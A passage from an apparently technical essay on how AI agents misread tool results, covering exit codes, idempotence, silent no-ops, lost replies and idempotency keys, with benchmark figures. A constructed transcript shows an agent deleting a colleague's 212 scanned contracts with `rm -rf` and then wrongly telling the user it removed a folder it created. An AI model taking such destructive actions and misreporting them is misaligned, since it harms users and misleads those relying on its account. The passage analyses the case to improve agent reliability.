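The right-hand column matters more for an agent, since a language model reads the text. The results there were fairly good, with a cause in 19 of 21 cases. The left-hand column shows what a harness can do before the model gets involved, such as deciding whether to repeat a call automatically. A harness that follows only the typed fields could often detect a failure but not determine what to do next. Mehan found the same reliance on text in the source code of ten of the sampled projects. In all 12 places where he found them building an error, the code combined the flag with text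 and did not use a standard error code.

The last row of the table is weaker evidence than it appears. MCP has no standard field for whether a retry is safe, so the zero for typed fields follows from the format. The zero for text comes from failures where retry safety hardly mattered, because calling a nonexistent tool again does no harm. Mehan avoided timeouts, rate limits and half-finished changes, where an agent most needs to know whether a retry is safe.

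The sample is also too small to show how common any of this is. Three of the 21 failures (14%) were success-shaped errors, but the 21 came from only ten servers, so the figure may reflect the habits of one or two programmers. Mehan alone judged the results, after a Python library had converted them to its own format. All ten servers were using versions of the protocol from 2025. The audit does show that success-shaped errors occur on public servers, and that a client can't rely on the flag alone to find every failure.

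### When an exit code is a reliable signal

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) write in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* that exit codes provide "unambiguous success/failure signals", much like test results. They are comparing agents that type commands with agents that operate a screen. An agent operating a screen has to work out from a screenshot whether a file was saved, while one at a command line gets text and an exit code.

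The comparison is fair, and the stronger claim also holds for many commands. If an agent runs `pytest` by itself, exit codes 0, 1 and 5 distinguish three situations that need different next steps. The exit code of `test -d build` shows whether a folder exists. In both cases, the code comes from the program the agent cares about, the agent can look up its meaning, and the program checks what the agent wants to know. The claim fails when any of these conditions is missing. In `pytest | tail -n 5`, the code comes from `tail` instead of `pytest`. Robocopy's codes don't have the usual meanings. The mistyped `find` command's code correctly shows whether the search ran, but the agent wanted to know whether the files were gone.

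Wang and colleagues are mainly worried about agents that ignore a clear signal. In what they call exit-code blindness, a command returns a nonzero code and the agent carries on with its plan. They propose a harness that blocks the next command until the model has written a diagnosis. This could prevent some damage, although they argue for the design without testing it. Because the block relies on exit codes, it would require a diagnosis every time `diff` found a difference, and it would let the failed test run through. A harness could reduce the false alarms with a list of each program's ordinary codes. It could also turn on `pipefail` by default, although this would occasionally return 141 for a pipeline that worked.

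### Programs written by people also mishandle errors

Ignoring a clear error signal is an old problem in software. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) studied 198 user-reported failures in five widely used distributed systems. Of these, 48 were catastrophic, meaning they affected all or most users. In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software had detected a non-fatal error and signalled it explicitly, but the error-handling code dealt with it incorrectly.

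In about a third of the catastrophic failures, the programmers had broken basic rules of error handling. For example, they had left the handler empty, had it only write to a log, or left a note to finish it later. An explicit signal therefore doesn't guarantee a sensible response, even in mature systems where people had time to decide in advance what each error should trigger. The study started from failures that had already reached users, so it doesn't show how often programmers handle errors badly overall.

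An agent makes that decision anew each time, and how well it decides depends on the model. Mehan also gave his 21 failed results to two small models, five times each, and asked whether the operation had succeeded and what to do next. With the results as the client had received them, Llama 3.2, with about three billion parameters, never mistook a failure for a success but wrongly repeated an identical call in 1 of 105 trials. Qwen 3.5, with 0.8 billion, had the same error signals but mistook a failure for a success in 5 trials and wrongly repeated an identical call in 24. Both are far smaller than the models people normally use as agents, so the rates don't carry over to those models.

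## What does it mean when a repeated action reports success?

Agents often repeat actions that have already worked. A summary may have removed the first attempt from the context, or the connection may have dropped before the reply arrived. Many tools accept the second request and report success again, whether or not it changed anything. The agent can usually continue, but it may misjudge what the repeated call did.

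### Idempotence concerns the state, not the reply

Setting a thermostat to 20 degrees twice has the same effect as setting it once, so the operation is idempotent. Turning it up by one degree isn't idempotent, because every repeat makes the room warmer.

More exactly, suppose an operation takes a system from state s to state f(s) and returns the reply r(s). The operation is idempotent if, for every state s,

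f(f(s)) = f(s).

This condition doesn't include the reply. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), the current standard for web requests, takes the same approach. It defines a type of request as idempotent if several identical requests have the same intended effect on the server as one. The word "intended" excludes side effects that the client didn't ask for, such as an extra line in the server's log. The standard adds that repeating the request will have the same effect, "though the response might differ". In 2013 a developer asked the standard's working group whether idempotent requests must return the same status code every time, and the reply that Tarreau (2013) quotes begins with "No".

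A call is a no-op if it leaves the state unchanged, i.e. f(s) = s. Immediately repeating an idempotent operation is always a no-op. The no-op is silent if the tool also gives the same reply after a real change. Idempotence doesn't require this silence, since a tool can return "created" the first time and "already existed" the second and still be idempotent.

In HTTP, a PUT request stores content at a given address. The server must answer 201 if this created something new, and 200 or 204 if it modified something already there. The standard has no separate code for a PUT whose content matched what the server already had.

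Designers value idempotence because it makes repeats safe, as with the payment an agent can resend after a timeout. It also simplifies setup scripts. Suppose a script creates ten folders on each of 50 servers and crashes partway through. If it uses `mkdir`, a second run gets errors for the folders that already exist. With `mkdir -p`, the script can run again from the top, and its author doesn't need to write code for every state a server might be in.

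A script may not be safe to repeat even if each of its commands is idempotent by itself. Suppose a script installs new settings by running `cp current.cfg previous.cfg` and then `cp new.cfg current.cfg`. After one run, `previous.cfg` contains the old settings. After a second run, both files contain the new settings and the old ones are gone. Both commands print nothing and return zero each time.

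Other people's changes cause a similar problem. *Faux idempotence*, an essay on a programmer's personal site, warns that someone else usually changes something between two runs of a script. For example, Amazon's file storage service, S3, keeps files in containers called buckets. According to AWS's *BucketAlreadyOwnedByYou*, creating a bucket that the same account already owns returns an error in every region except North Virginia, where the call returns 200, the code for success, and resets the bucket's access lists. If a colleague has used those lists to give an auditor access, an agent that repeats its create request in that region will lock the auditor out and receive a success response.

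### What common commands return the second time

The commands below differ in how much they reveal when there is nothing to do.

| Request | Reply after a change | Reply when nothing changed |
|---|---|---|
| `mkdir -p reports` | No output, exit code 0 | No output, exit code 0 |
| `mkdir -pv reports` | A line naming the new folder, exit code 0 | No output, exit code 0 |
| `rm -f old.log` | No output, exit code 0 | No output, exit code 0 |
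| Delete a list of files in S3 | Each file listed as deleted | Each file listed as deleted |
| `CREATE TABLE IF NOT EXISTS` in PostgreSQL | `CREATE TABLE` | A notice that the table exists, then `CREATE TABLE` |

The standards require some commands to report no error when they have nothing to do. The Open Group's *mkdir* states that with `-p`, the command ignores an existing directory "without error". The Open Group's *rm* (2024) likewise states that `rm -f` must not print an error message or change its exit code when a named file doesn't exist. The 2024 edition added a `-v` option to `rm`, which lists each file as the command removes it.

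Paquier, a developer of the widely used database PostgreSQL, published a session in which two attempts to create the same table both end with `CREATE TABLE`, but the second also produces the notice "already exists, skipping". An agent that runs the command in a terminal will normally receive both lines. But database libraries often deliver notices separately from the reply to a statement, so a tool built on one may return only `CREATE TABLE`.

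### A constructed example of a wrongful deletion

In this constructed transcript, a user asks an agent to make a report, put it on the desktop and clean up afterwards.

| Command | Result the agent receives | What happens on the disk |
|---|---|---|
| `mkdir -p export` | No output, exit code 0 | Nothing, because a colleague made `export` in March and keeps 212 scanned contracts there |
| `python3 report.py --out export/report.pdf` | "Wrote export/report.pdf" | The report joins the scans |
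| `cp export/report.pdf ~/Desktop/` | No output, exit code 0 | The desktop now has a copy of the report |
| `rm -rf export` | No output, exit code 0 | The report and all 212 scans are gone |

The agent then tells the user, "I've removed the temporary folder I created." Every command worked as documented, but the agent wrongly concluded from the first result that it had created the folder and could therefore delete everything inside.

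It didn't matter who had made the folder until the fourth command, and by then the agent had no record that the folder had existed before the first. Listing the folder before deleting it would have revealed the scans. But if the colleague had kept older reports there instead, the agent might have mistaken them for its own output. The first command was the best opportunity to learn that the folder already existed, because `mkdir` has to handle an existing folder differently from a missing one. With `-p`, it doesn't report which it found.

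The agent could have avoided the loss in several ways. Plain `mkdir export` fails if the folder exists, so a success means the command created it. This is more reliable than checking whether the folder exists and then creating it, because another program could create it between the two steps. `mktemp -d` creates a new folder with an unused name. GNU `mkdir` also has a `-v` option that prints a message only for folders the command creates, but the agent would have to notice that the message was missing.

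It could also have cleaned up more carefully by deleting `report.pdf` and then running `rmdir export`, which removes only empty folders. If the folder was new, this would remove it, and if it held the scans, `rmdir` would fail and leave them alone. At worst, this would delete an empty folder that someone else had made.

### Wrong settings, wrong names and wrong explanations

An agent may also assume that an existing resource has the settings it asked for. The command `mkdir -p -m 700 keys` is meant to create a directory that only its owner can open. According to GNU, the `-m` option sets the permissions of directories that the command creates. If `keys` already exists and every user on the machine can read it, the command prints nothing, returns zero and leaves the permissions unchanged. If the agent then stores passwords there, it exposes them to those users.

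Samokhvalov (2021), in *Three cases against IF NOT EXISTS / IF EXISTS in Postgres DDL*, shows the same problem in a database. He created a table with one column, `id`, then ran `CREATE TABLE IF NOT EXISTS` with the same table name and three columns, `id`, `title` and `created_at`. PostgreSQL issued its notice, returned `CREATE TABLE` and left the table with one column. PostgreSQL's *CREATE TABLE* warns that there is "no guarantee" that the existing table resembles the one in the request. The notice shows only that the name is taken. An agent would probably discover the missing columns when it tried to add a title. If the tables differed only in a default value or a rule against duplicates, it might add thousands of rows before anyone noticed.

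With deletions, the risk is a mistyped name. If an agent runs `rm -f credentails.json`, the file `credentials.json` remains, but the command returns the same result as a successful deletion. The agent may then tell the user that the folder is safe to publish. Plain `rm` would have reported that the mistyped file doesn't exist.

An agent may add `-f` to avoid a confirmation prompt that nobody will answer, but plain `rm` won't prompt either if the harness runs commands without a terminal. Under The Open Group's rules, `rm` asks for confirmation only if the command includes `-i`, or if the file is write-protected and the input comes from a terminal.

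Cloud storage can mislead an agent more than the silence of `rm -f`, which leaves the outcome open, because it can explicitly confirm the deletion of a file that never existed. S3 accepts up to 1,000 names in one deletion request and, according to AWS's *DeleteObjects*, "confirms the deletion by returning the result as deleted" even if a file isn't found. In *s3 deleteobjects api call reports that it successfully deleted an object*, a post on AWS's support forum, a user describes testing this with a mix of real and invented names. S3 rejected some of the invented entries because their version numbers didn't exist, but listed another file that had never existed as deleted.

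AWS's *DeleteObject* describes a safer method for single files. Each stored file has an ETag, an identifier that changes with its content. An agent can look up the ETag and include it in the deletion request, and S3 will reject the request if the ETag no longer matches. The lookup would normally reveal a mistyped name, and S3 would not delete a file that a colleague had replaced since the lookup. This method requires an extra call for each file.

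Silent no-ops can also lead an agent to think its last action fixed a fault, as could easily happen in an example from Samokhvalov's article. He filled a table with ten million rows, set a time limit of one millisecond and began to build an index, which speeds up searches. The build failed, as he intended, but left behind an unfinished index marked invalid. When he repeated the command with `IF NOT EXISTS` and no time limit, PostgreSQL found an index of that name, skipped the work and returned the success message `CREATE INDEX`.

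An agent trying to fix a slow search could follow the same steps. Its first attempt times out, its second reports success, and it tells the user that the database now has the index. PostgreSQL doesn't use invalid indexes for searches, so the one left by the first attempt can't help. But if the evening rush ends in the meantime, searches will get faster anyway, and the agent will seem to have evidence that its fix worked. To find out whether the index is valid, it would have to query the `indisvalid` column in the database's list of indexes. Samokhvalov's usual remedy is to delete any leftover index and then build it again without `IF NOT EXISTS`, so that a name conflict causes an error.

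A no-op during testing can hide a mistake that does damage later. Samokhvalov also describes an upgrade script whose "undo" part should delete one new table but mistakenly includes a second line, `drop table if exists mytable`. The test database has no such table, so the line does nothing and all the tests pass. Without `if exists`, the line would have stopped the test. If a customer who has an older table called `mytable` reverses the upgrade, the script deletes that table. An agent that tests its script in an empty sandbox runs the same risk.

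Samokhvalov runs a company that sells database testing tools, so he has a commercial interest in careful testing, but anyone with PostgreSQL can repeat his sessions. He still recommends these options for scripts that rebuild a test database from scratch, where the purpose is to delete whatever was there before.

### Tools that report whether anything changed

Several server management tools already distinguish a change from a no-op. They are also idempotent, so repeating an action remains safe.

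| Tool | Result after a change | Result when nothing needed to change |
|---|---|---|
| `kubectl apply` | `created` or `configured` | `unchanged` |
| Ansible | `changed` | `ok` |
| Terraform | Numbers of resources added, changed and destroyed | `No changes` |

`kubectl` controls Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across a group of machines. A user describes the desired setup in a file, and `kubectl apply` creates or updates each part to match. In an example from TheServerSide's *Kubectl apply vs create Whats the difference*, a user raises the number of running copies of a program from three to four, and the command prints `configured` before the fourth copy is available. The message therefore means that Kubernetes has accepted the new description, not that the extra copy is running.

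`kubectl apply` can also report `unchanged` when the running system has changed since the agent set it up. According to the Kubernetes documentation, the command preserves changes that people have made directly to the running system, without copying them back into the file. If the file doesn't specify the number of copies and a colleague has raised it to ten, the agent can still receive `unchanged`.

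`kubectl apply` prints different text depending on whether it changed anything, but its exit code is zero either way. Coleman (2017), in *kubectl apply should have a way to indicate "no change"*, asked for an option to return a special code when nothing had changed. He argued that a no-op is also a success, and that programs shouldn't have to search the printed text to detect one. Scripts and harnesses that need a code can first run `kubectl diff`, which previews the changes and returns 1 if there are any.

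Ansible sets up computers by working through a list of tasks. It prints `ok` if a task's requested state already held and `changed` if the task altered something. An administrator can also have Ansible act on this result, for example by restarting a web server only if the task that writes the server's settings file reports `changed`.

The reliability of Ansible's report depends on which module runs the task. The `file` module compares an existing folder, including its permissions, with what the task specifies. If the task specifies a private folder and the existing one is open to everyone, the module corrects the permissions and reports `changed`, whereas `mkdir -p -m 700` would leave them unchanged. But if a task runs `mkdir -p` as a shell command, Ansible generally can't detect what the command did. By default it reports `changed` every time, even when the folder already existed. An agent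 that took this `changed` literally could make the same mistake as the agent that deleted the scans.

Terraform creates servers, networks and other cloud resources from a written description. Before it acts, it compares that description with the current state and lists what it would create, change or destroy. With the option `-detailed-exitcode`, `terraform plan` returns 0 if there is nothing to change, 1 for an error and 2 if there are changes, so a script can tell these cases apart.

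Terraform keeps a record of the resources it manages, and `terraform destroy` removes only those. This record shows ownership more directly than a status word does because it outlasts the agent's context, so a new session can still find out which resources belong to the project. The record can be wrong if someone adds an existing resource to it, but it's a better basis for deciding what to delete than an agent's memory of a successful command.

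### Two guides that disagree about "already exists"

Two online guides to writing command-line tools for agents treat this convention differently. Agent-First CLI's *Idempotent Operations* argues that "already exists" is not an error for an agent. Its example is `docker network create my-net`, which creates a network for software containers and fails with exit code 1 when run a second time. An agent that retries after every failure could repeat the command indefinitely, and a script that stops at the first error would abort even though the network it needs exists. The guide recommends that the command return zero, and says that who created the network is "irrelevant to the outcome".

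CLI Agent Spec's *Idempotency & Safe Retries* covers success reports that don't show whether a command changed anything. In its example, an agent runs `tool deploy --version 1.2.3` twice. The first run installs the new version and the second does nothing, but both return zero and print the same text. The guide calls for every result to include an `effect` field, with a value such as `created`, `updated`, `noop` or `deleted`. For the second run, the value would be `noop`, with the reason "Already at version 1.2.3".

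An agent may soon need to know whether a successful command changed anything. Suppose a website breaks five minutes after a command to install version 1.2.3 reports success. If the command installed that version, returning to the previous one is a sensible first step. If version 1.2.3 had already been running for a week, the agent should look for another cause.

The guides are closer in practice than their wording suggests. Agent-First CLI's example returns exit code 0 with the status `already_exists`, so callers who care about the difference can check. It also suggests separate commands, with `create` for strict creation and `ensure` for cases where an existing resource will do. Both guides would let a script continue and give the model a way to detect the no-op. They differ more in their advice to people who build agents. Agent-First CLI recommends catching an "already exists" error, recording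 it in a low-priority log and treating it as success. If the harness does this before the model sees the result, the model loses the information the status field was meant to provide.

Treating "already exists" as plain success keeps scripts simple and avoids pointless retries. It works well when the agent only needs the resource to exist and any version will do. Contrary to the guide's claim, it matters who created the resource if the agent later has to delete it, rely on its settings or explain its own actions. For deletions, Agent-First CLI argues that if the resource is absent, the desired state already holds. But if the agent gave the wrong name, the resource it meant to delete may still exist.

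An explicit marker preserves these distinctions, but the tool's author has to determine whether anything changed, which may require an extra lookup before a deletion. The marker can also mislead. If a tool returns `noop` after comparing only the name and not the settings, the agent may conclude that the existing resource is exactly what it asked for. PostgreSQL's notice is accurate because it mentions only the name.

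A marker also helps only if the agent acts on it. Suppose the folder name is already taken in 20 of 1,000 jobs like the one with the scans. With `mkdir -p`, an agent that always deletes the folder afterwards destroys 20 folders it didn't create. If the result includes `already_exists` but the agent overlooks it one time in four, it still destroys five. Using `mkdir` without `-p` and joining it to the following commands with `&&` stops all 20 jobs, because the shell acts on the exit code whether or not the agent notices it. The drawback is that the agent has to choose another name in all 20 jobs, even where reusing the folder would have been harmless.

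The rate of one in four is invented, and neither guide offers a real one. Both argue from examples and cite no controlled experiment that isolates the effect of this convention. Such an experiment would give the same model the same tasks with two versions of a tool that differ only in whether they mark no-ops. In some tasks, the resource would already exist, with the wrong settings or someone else's files in it, and researchers would count how often the agent deleted or misused it. The examples show that a silent no-op can mislead an agent, but not how often it misleads current models.

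## What can an agent do when it cannot tell whether an action happened?

Sometimes an agent sends a request that changes something and gets a timeout instead of an answer. It may do the work twice if it sends the request again, or leave the work undone if it moves on. Engineers have dealt with this problem for decades, and in 2026 several research groups measured how well agents handle it.

### How a reply gets lost

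Suppose an agent asks a billing service to charge a customer €80. The benchmark built by Wang reproduces the fault as a fixed sequence:

1. The server accepts the request.
2. The billing program starts work on it.
3. The program commits the charge, which makes it permanent.
4. The server generates a reply.
5. The reply disappears on its way back.

The model receives only a timeout error, which looks the same whether the charge went through or the request never arrived. A third possibility is that the request is still in a queue and will go through in two minutes. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, work out what each response leads to in these three situations. For the €80 charge, the customer ends up paying this many times:

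| What the agent does after the timeout | The request never ran | The request is still on its way | The charge went through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sends the request again | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Sends it again with the original idempotency key | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Without an idempotency key, neither stopping nor resending is safe in every case. As with the shop's lock, knowing how often each case occurs would help the agent choose the option likely to do less harm, but it still wouldn't know which customers had paid.

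Computer scientists illustrate the difficulty with the Two Generals' Problem. Two armies on opposite sides of a valley can win only if they attack together, and their messengers must cross enemy ground. One general sends "Attack at dawn" but can't be sure it arrived, so he wants a confirmation. The other general then can't be sure the confirmation arrived.

No fixed number of messages solves this. Suppose some plan worked, and take one with the fewest messages. The general who sends the last message must attack whether or not it arrives, because he can't tell. The other general must therefore attack even if it doesn't arrive, or one army would sometimes attack alone. But then the plan would work without the last message, which contradicts the choice of a plan with the fewest messages.

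A confirmation of the confirmation therefore wouldn't help the agent. But the agent's task is easier than the generals' in that it doesn't have to act at the same moment as the server. It only needs the customer to pay once, and a server that recognises repeated requests can ensure this as long as one of them eventually gets through.

### Databases with an error for "unknown"

Some databases report an unknown outcome separately from success and failure. The documentation for CockroachDB, a distributed database, describes an error with the message "result is ambiguous" and the code 40003, whose standard name is `statement_completion_unknown`. The error can appear when a machine crashes, the network fails or a request times out while the database is committing a transaction, which is a group of changes that take effect together or not at all.

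The error applies only to a commit or a statement run outside a transaction, because only these can have an unknown result. If the connection drops before the transaction has tried to commit, the database discards the changes and the agent can start again. CockroachDB uses a separate code, 40001, for a transaction that failed because it conflicted with another one and needs a retry. If a tool reports both codes as "database error", the agent can't tell which one it received, and only 40001 calls for a plain retry.

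According to Cockroach Labs, retrying after the ambiguous error is safe if the transaction is idempotent. If it isn't, as with a command that adds one to a counter, the developer has to decide whether it would be worse to apply the change twice or to show the user an error. One extra page view in a count hardly matters, but most people would prefer an error to a duplicate payment.

Couchbase, another database maker, also has an "ambiguous" transaction error, which can be hard for an application to handle, according to the company's documentation. A background process later settles the transaction, usually within a minute under the default settings. If the transaction had not reached its commit point, the process tries to undo it. An agent that reads the data immediately after the error may therefore see a state that is about to change.

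### Idempotency keys

An idempotency key lets an agent retry safely even when it doesn't know whether the first request took effect. The client creates an identifier for the intended operation, such as `invoice-4417-charge`, and sends it with the request. The server stores the key and the outcome. If another request arrives with the same key, the server returns the stored outcome instead of making another charge.

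*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how much idempotency keys help agents. Li ran 25,930 episodes with nine models in a sandbox of six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. A hidden ledger recorded every effect, so duplicates counted even if the agent later reversed them. Originally, only 2 of the 11 kinds of write that needed a key accepted one. When Li let all 11 accept keys and mentioned this in the tool descriptions, agents attached a key in 98% of episodes, and the share of episodes with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%.

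Whether a retry duplicates the action depends almost entirely on whether the agent uses the same key both times. Li examined cases in which an agent resent a write while the first request was still on its way. The agent reused the original key 432 times and caused no duplicates. In 56 cases the first attempt had no key, so the server had nothing to match, and 68% of these produced a duplicate. In two cases the agent invented a new key for the retry, for example by adding `-retry1` to the old one, and both produced a duplicate.

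Other text in the context can also lead a model to the wrong key. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna a timeout, the original key and a full explanation of the rules, with the model's reasoning turned off. It chose to retry with the original key in all 40 trials. When they added the line "Candidate recovery key: key-B", naming a key that would not prevent a duplicate, it chose the original key in only 10 of 40 trials. It used the wrong key in 11 and left the matter unresolved in the other 19. When they labelled the wrong key "Alternative key string" instead, the model chose correctly 39 times. Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time, so the weakness may be specific to this model or this setting. A harness can avoid the risk by storing the original key and attaching it to every retry.

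The server must also recognise a repeat even while the first request is still running, and it must store the key long enough to recognise later retries. In the setup used by Liu and colleagues, the server keeps keys for 24 hours, so an agent that resumes a task after a weekend can't rely on the key from Friday. The billing service in Li's sandbox follows the rules of Stripe, a payment company. It rejects a request that reuses a key with a different amount, because the client has probably made a mistake.

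In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) compute the key from the agent's name, the type of action, its contents and a time interval. The harness should compute such a key once and store it, because a key computed again after the interval ends would be different. If the user wants two identical purchases within the same interval, both would get the same key, and the server would carry out only one. A key tied to the user's order number avoids both problems.

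### Conditional writes

Some tools accept a condition in place of a key. In Li's sandbox, an agent can ask the ticket service to mark a ticket as resolved only if its status is still "open". If the first request went through and the agent sends it again, the server returns a 409 error because the ticket is no longer open. This also works if the first request is late, since whichever request arrives second is rejected.

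A 409 shows that the ticket changed, but a colleague may have made the change. A status can also return to an earlier value. If the agent's first request resolves the ticket and a colleague reopens it, the repeated request finds it open and resolves it again, undoing the colleague's change. A version number that rises with every change prevents this, as long as the agent resends the number it read before its first attempt rather than a new one.

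Conditional updates suit records that already exist. An email has no earlier version to check against, so a mail service needs idempotency keys or another way to recognise a repeated request.

### Checking before retrying

Many services offer neither keys nor conditions. The usual approach is then to read the state after a timeout and repeat the action only if it hasn't happened. Mansoor and colleagues put this logic in a wrapper, a layer of code between the model and the tool. After an unclear reply, the wrapper waits briefly and runs a check that returns one of three values:

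| Result of the check | Meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| True | The intended state holds | Report success without repeating the action |
| False | The intended state doesn't hold | Repeat the action with the same key |
| Unknown | The evidence doesn't settle it | Wait and check again |

The third value matters because many services show a change only after a delay. A new email may take two minutes to appear in the Sent folder. During that time, a check with only two values would return "false", and the agent would send the email again. However, the wrapper returns "failure" when its attempts run out, even if the last check was inconclusive, so the model can still receive a definite answer that no check has confirmed.

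The check also has to cover everything the action was meant to do. For an invoice, Mansoor and colleagues require that the row exists and has the right invoice number and amount. A check for the row alone would accept a half-written record. Somebody has to write these conditions for each task, because software can't infer them from the call.

The researchers tested the wrapper on two simulated tasks with a small model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite. In one task, the agent created a customer record, activated it and sent a single welcome message. In the other, it recorded an invoice. The simulator injected timeouts, delayed reads, partial writes and conflicts at three levels, with timeout probabilities of 5%, 20% and 35%. The researchers ran each combination of task, level and method 25 times, for a total of 300 runs.

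| Task | Fault level | Runs with duplicates, plain retry | Runs with duplicates, wrapper | Task success, plain retry | Task success, wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate customer | Low | 20% | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| Activate customer | Medium | 44% | 16% | 84% | 100% |
| Activate customer | High | 72% | 20% | 64% | 100% |
| Record invoice | Low | 32% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Record invoice | Medium | 52% | 16% | 96% | 96% |
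| Record invoice | High | 76% | 20% | 96% | 100% |

At the high level, the wrapper cut runs with duplicates from 18 to 5 out of 25 in the customer task, and from 19 to 5 in the invoice task. Drops this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. The smaller differences at the low and medium levels of the customer task narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance. The invoice results also show why a test should count duplicates separately from checking the final state. With plain retries at the high level, 96% of runs ended in the right final state, although 76% had repeated an effect.

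The comparison somewhat overstates the wrapper's benefit, because the other agent was instructed to retry failed calls without checking and to leave out keys. Stronger models check without a wrapper. In Li's sandbox, where the instructions asked for every action to happen exactly once, six leading models caused a duplicate in only 0.5% of episodes with a lost reply. When Li put a similar wrapper around four models, the share of episodes in which every effect happened exactly once rose from 59% to 62% for the weakest model and changed by at most one percentage point for the other three.

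Mansoor and colleagues then tested which part of the wrapper was responsible for its results, using the customer task at the medium level in a separate set of runs. Plain retrying succeeded in about 58% of runs and caused duplicates in 42%. Checking without ever retrying succeeded in 80% and caused duplicates in 20%. The full wrapper, which checks and then retries if needed, succeeded in 72% and caused duplicates in 28%. Checking alone did about as well as the full wrapper. Even with 50 runs per version, chance could easily produce the gap between them, so the results don't show that adding retries does harm.

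A likely reason is that the simulated timeouts occurred after the request had left for the server, so the action had often succeeded and needed no retry. On a network that loses requests before they arrive, an agent that never retries would leave much more work undone.

### When the first request is still on its way

An accurate check can still mislead an agent when the action is pending. Suppose the agent reads the list of charges, finds none and resends the request. If the first request was waiting in a queue, it goes through a minute later and the customer pays twice.

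Li proves that, for a write without a key, checking cannot guarantee that the task is completed without duplicates unless the agent knows how long a request can be delayed. The proof uses two cases. In the first, the original request never runs, and in the second, it runs after a delay d. An agent that always completes the task within some time T in the first case must resend the request before T is up. If d is longer than T plus the lag in the service's reads, every check before then returns the same result in both cases. The agent therefore resends in the second case too, and the delayed request creates a duplicate. This is another example of operational ambiguity, which remains here even though the agent can check the service.

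The leading models in Li's tests almost never duplicated an action after a lost reply, but they did so in 56% of episodes when the first request was delayed by 90 seconds. Some agents waited before resending, but not for long enough, and all 123 that waited at least a minute still caused a duplicate. If the server sends an email at 90 seconds and the Sent folder lags by 120 seconds, the email may not appear there until 210 seconds. An agent that times out before 90 seconds and then waits for the documented lag will check the folder too early.

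Waiting works if the service states the longest possible delay and that delay is short. With the delay fixed at 90 seconds, a harness that waited 120 seconds plus the read lag before checking got 99% of episodes exactly right. When Li varied the delay between 40 seconds and two hours, waiting an hour got only 84% right, and the average episode took 50 simulated minutes. Agents that could attach keys to every write got 92% right in under a minute. The exact figures depend on the delays Li chose, but any fixed wait fails for requests that take longer than the wait.

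An agent needs facts that a list of charges doesn't contain before it can treat "not found" as permission to retry. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including how long a change takes to become visible, the latest time at which an accepted request can still take effect, and whether a query describes the present state or the history of a particular attempt. If the service doesn't offer these facts, the agent can't get them from its own log, which records only what the agent sent.

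A model may not combine the facts well even when it has them. The same study tested two locally run models on 58 recovery problems, with a filter that blocked unsafe actions. When a planning program recommended each next step, the agents finished with an outcome that the available evidence could confirm in 30 cases, compared with 9 without the recommendations. The planner had a complete list of the possible delays and failures, which a real service rarely provides.

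### Changing only the interface

These results depend on the quality of both the model and the tool. Wang's benchmark separates the two by running each task in pairs, with the same starting state, injected fault and model but a different interface. The richer interface may return more information about what happened or enforce a condition, but it may not do the agent's task. Wang set the tasks and measures before running three models, Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, on six groups of tasks. The runs produced 2,385 rows of results.

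| Fault | What the richer interface added | Change in bad outcomes, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The reply is lost after the action succeeds | Recognition of repeated requests | 56.9 fewer duplicate effects |
| The record or the agent's permission changes before it acts | Conditions on the write | 50.0 fewer unsafe commits |
| The tool reports the wrong outcome | A check of the resulting state | 27.8 fewer incorrect final claims |

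An unsafe commit is a change the agent should no longer have made, such as an update based on an old copy of a record. Wang counts a refusal as correct in that situation, so an agent can score well by leaving the record alone. The first two results each come from 72 matched pairs, and the estimates are rough. For duplicates, the 95% confidence interval runs from 37.5 to 76.4 points.

The check's effect on final claims differed widely between models. It reduced incorrect claims by 47.9 points for DeepSeek and 35.4 for Qwen, but did not reduce them for GPT. GPT could use the evidence, but its reports were already cautious enough to avoid those claims without it. GPT also gained less than the other two on duplicates. A careful model can thus make up for part of what a weaker interface lacks, at least when deciding what to tell the user.

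Being careful didn't help the models recover interrupted work. When Wang broke the connection during a long operation, all three models recovered every time if the interface let them resume it, and never if it didn't. Likewise, when the program running the agent lost its memory of the operation, they always recovered if the interface had a stored copy and never if it didn't. These 100-point differences are nearly guaranteed by the test's design, because a model can't resume an operation if the tool provides no way to do so. In a separate test, showing the model only the relevant tools reduced the context by about 4,000 tokens without making the right tool harder to find.

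Wang injected faults into simulated systems, as did Mansoor and colleagues, so neither study measured how often replies go missing in ordinary use. Wang repeated the safety tests on SQLite, a small real database, where the weaker interfaces produced nine duplicates and three unsafe commits and the stronger ones produced none. The simulator is therefore less likely to explain the result, but SQLite is much simpler than a payment network. If a service loses one reply in 10,000, cutting the rate of duplicates after a lost reply by 56.9 percentage points prevents about six duplicates in 100,000 calls. Whether this is worth the effort depends on how much harm a duplicate does.

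### Hidden retries and unfinished work

Software around the model may resend a request before the model learns of any problem, so even a careful model has no chance to check whether the first request took effect. *Same Error, Different Recovery*, a November 2026 paper that surveyed common agent frameworks, notes that a plugin for Google's framework retries a failed tool up to three times and that LangChain also offers retry software. In Li's tests, a layer that silently repeated requests after timeouts and server errors lowered the share of episodes with every effect exactly right from 72% to 50%. Automatic retries are reasonable for reads, and for writes that the software resends with the same idempotency key.

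Agents can also fail by doing too little. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from the team behind the recovery planner, tested 15 open-weight models on 12 tasks that each required a change, such as a booking. To create a fault, it made the first attempt at the change return an unclear status. When the change had gone through, the agents completed 67 of 180 runs, close to the 70 of 180 they completed without the fault. When it hadn't, they completed only 14. In 235 of the 310 runs where the fault occurred, the agent neither successfully checked the relevant state nor successfully retried. Many of these models were weak to begin with, but the result shows that a rule of never retrying would leave tasks unfinished.

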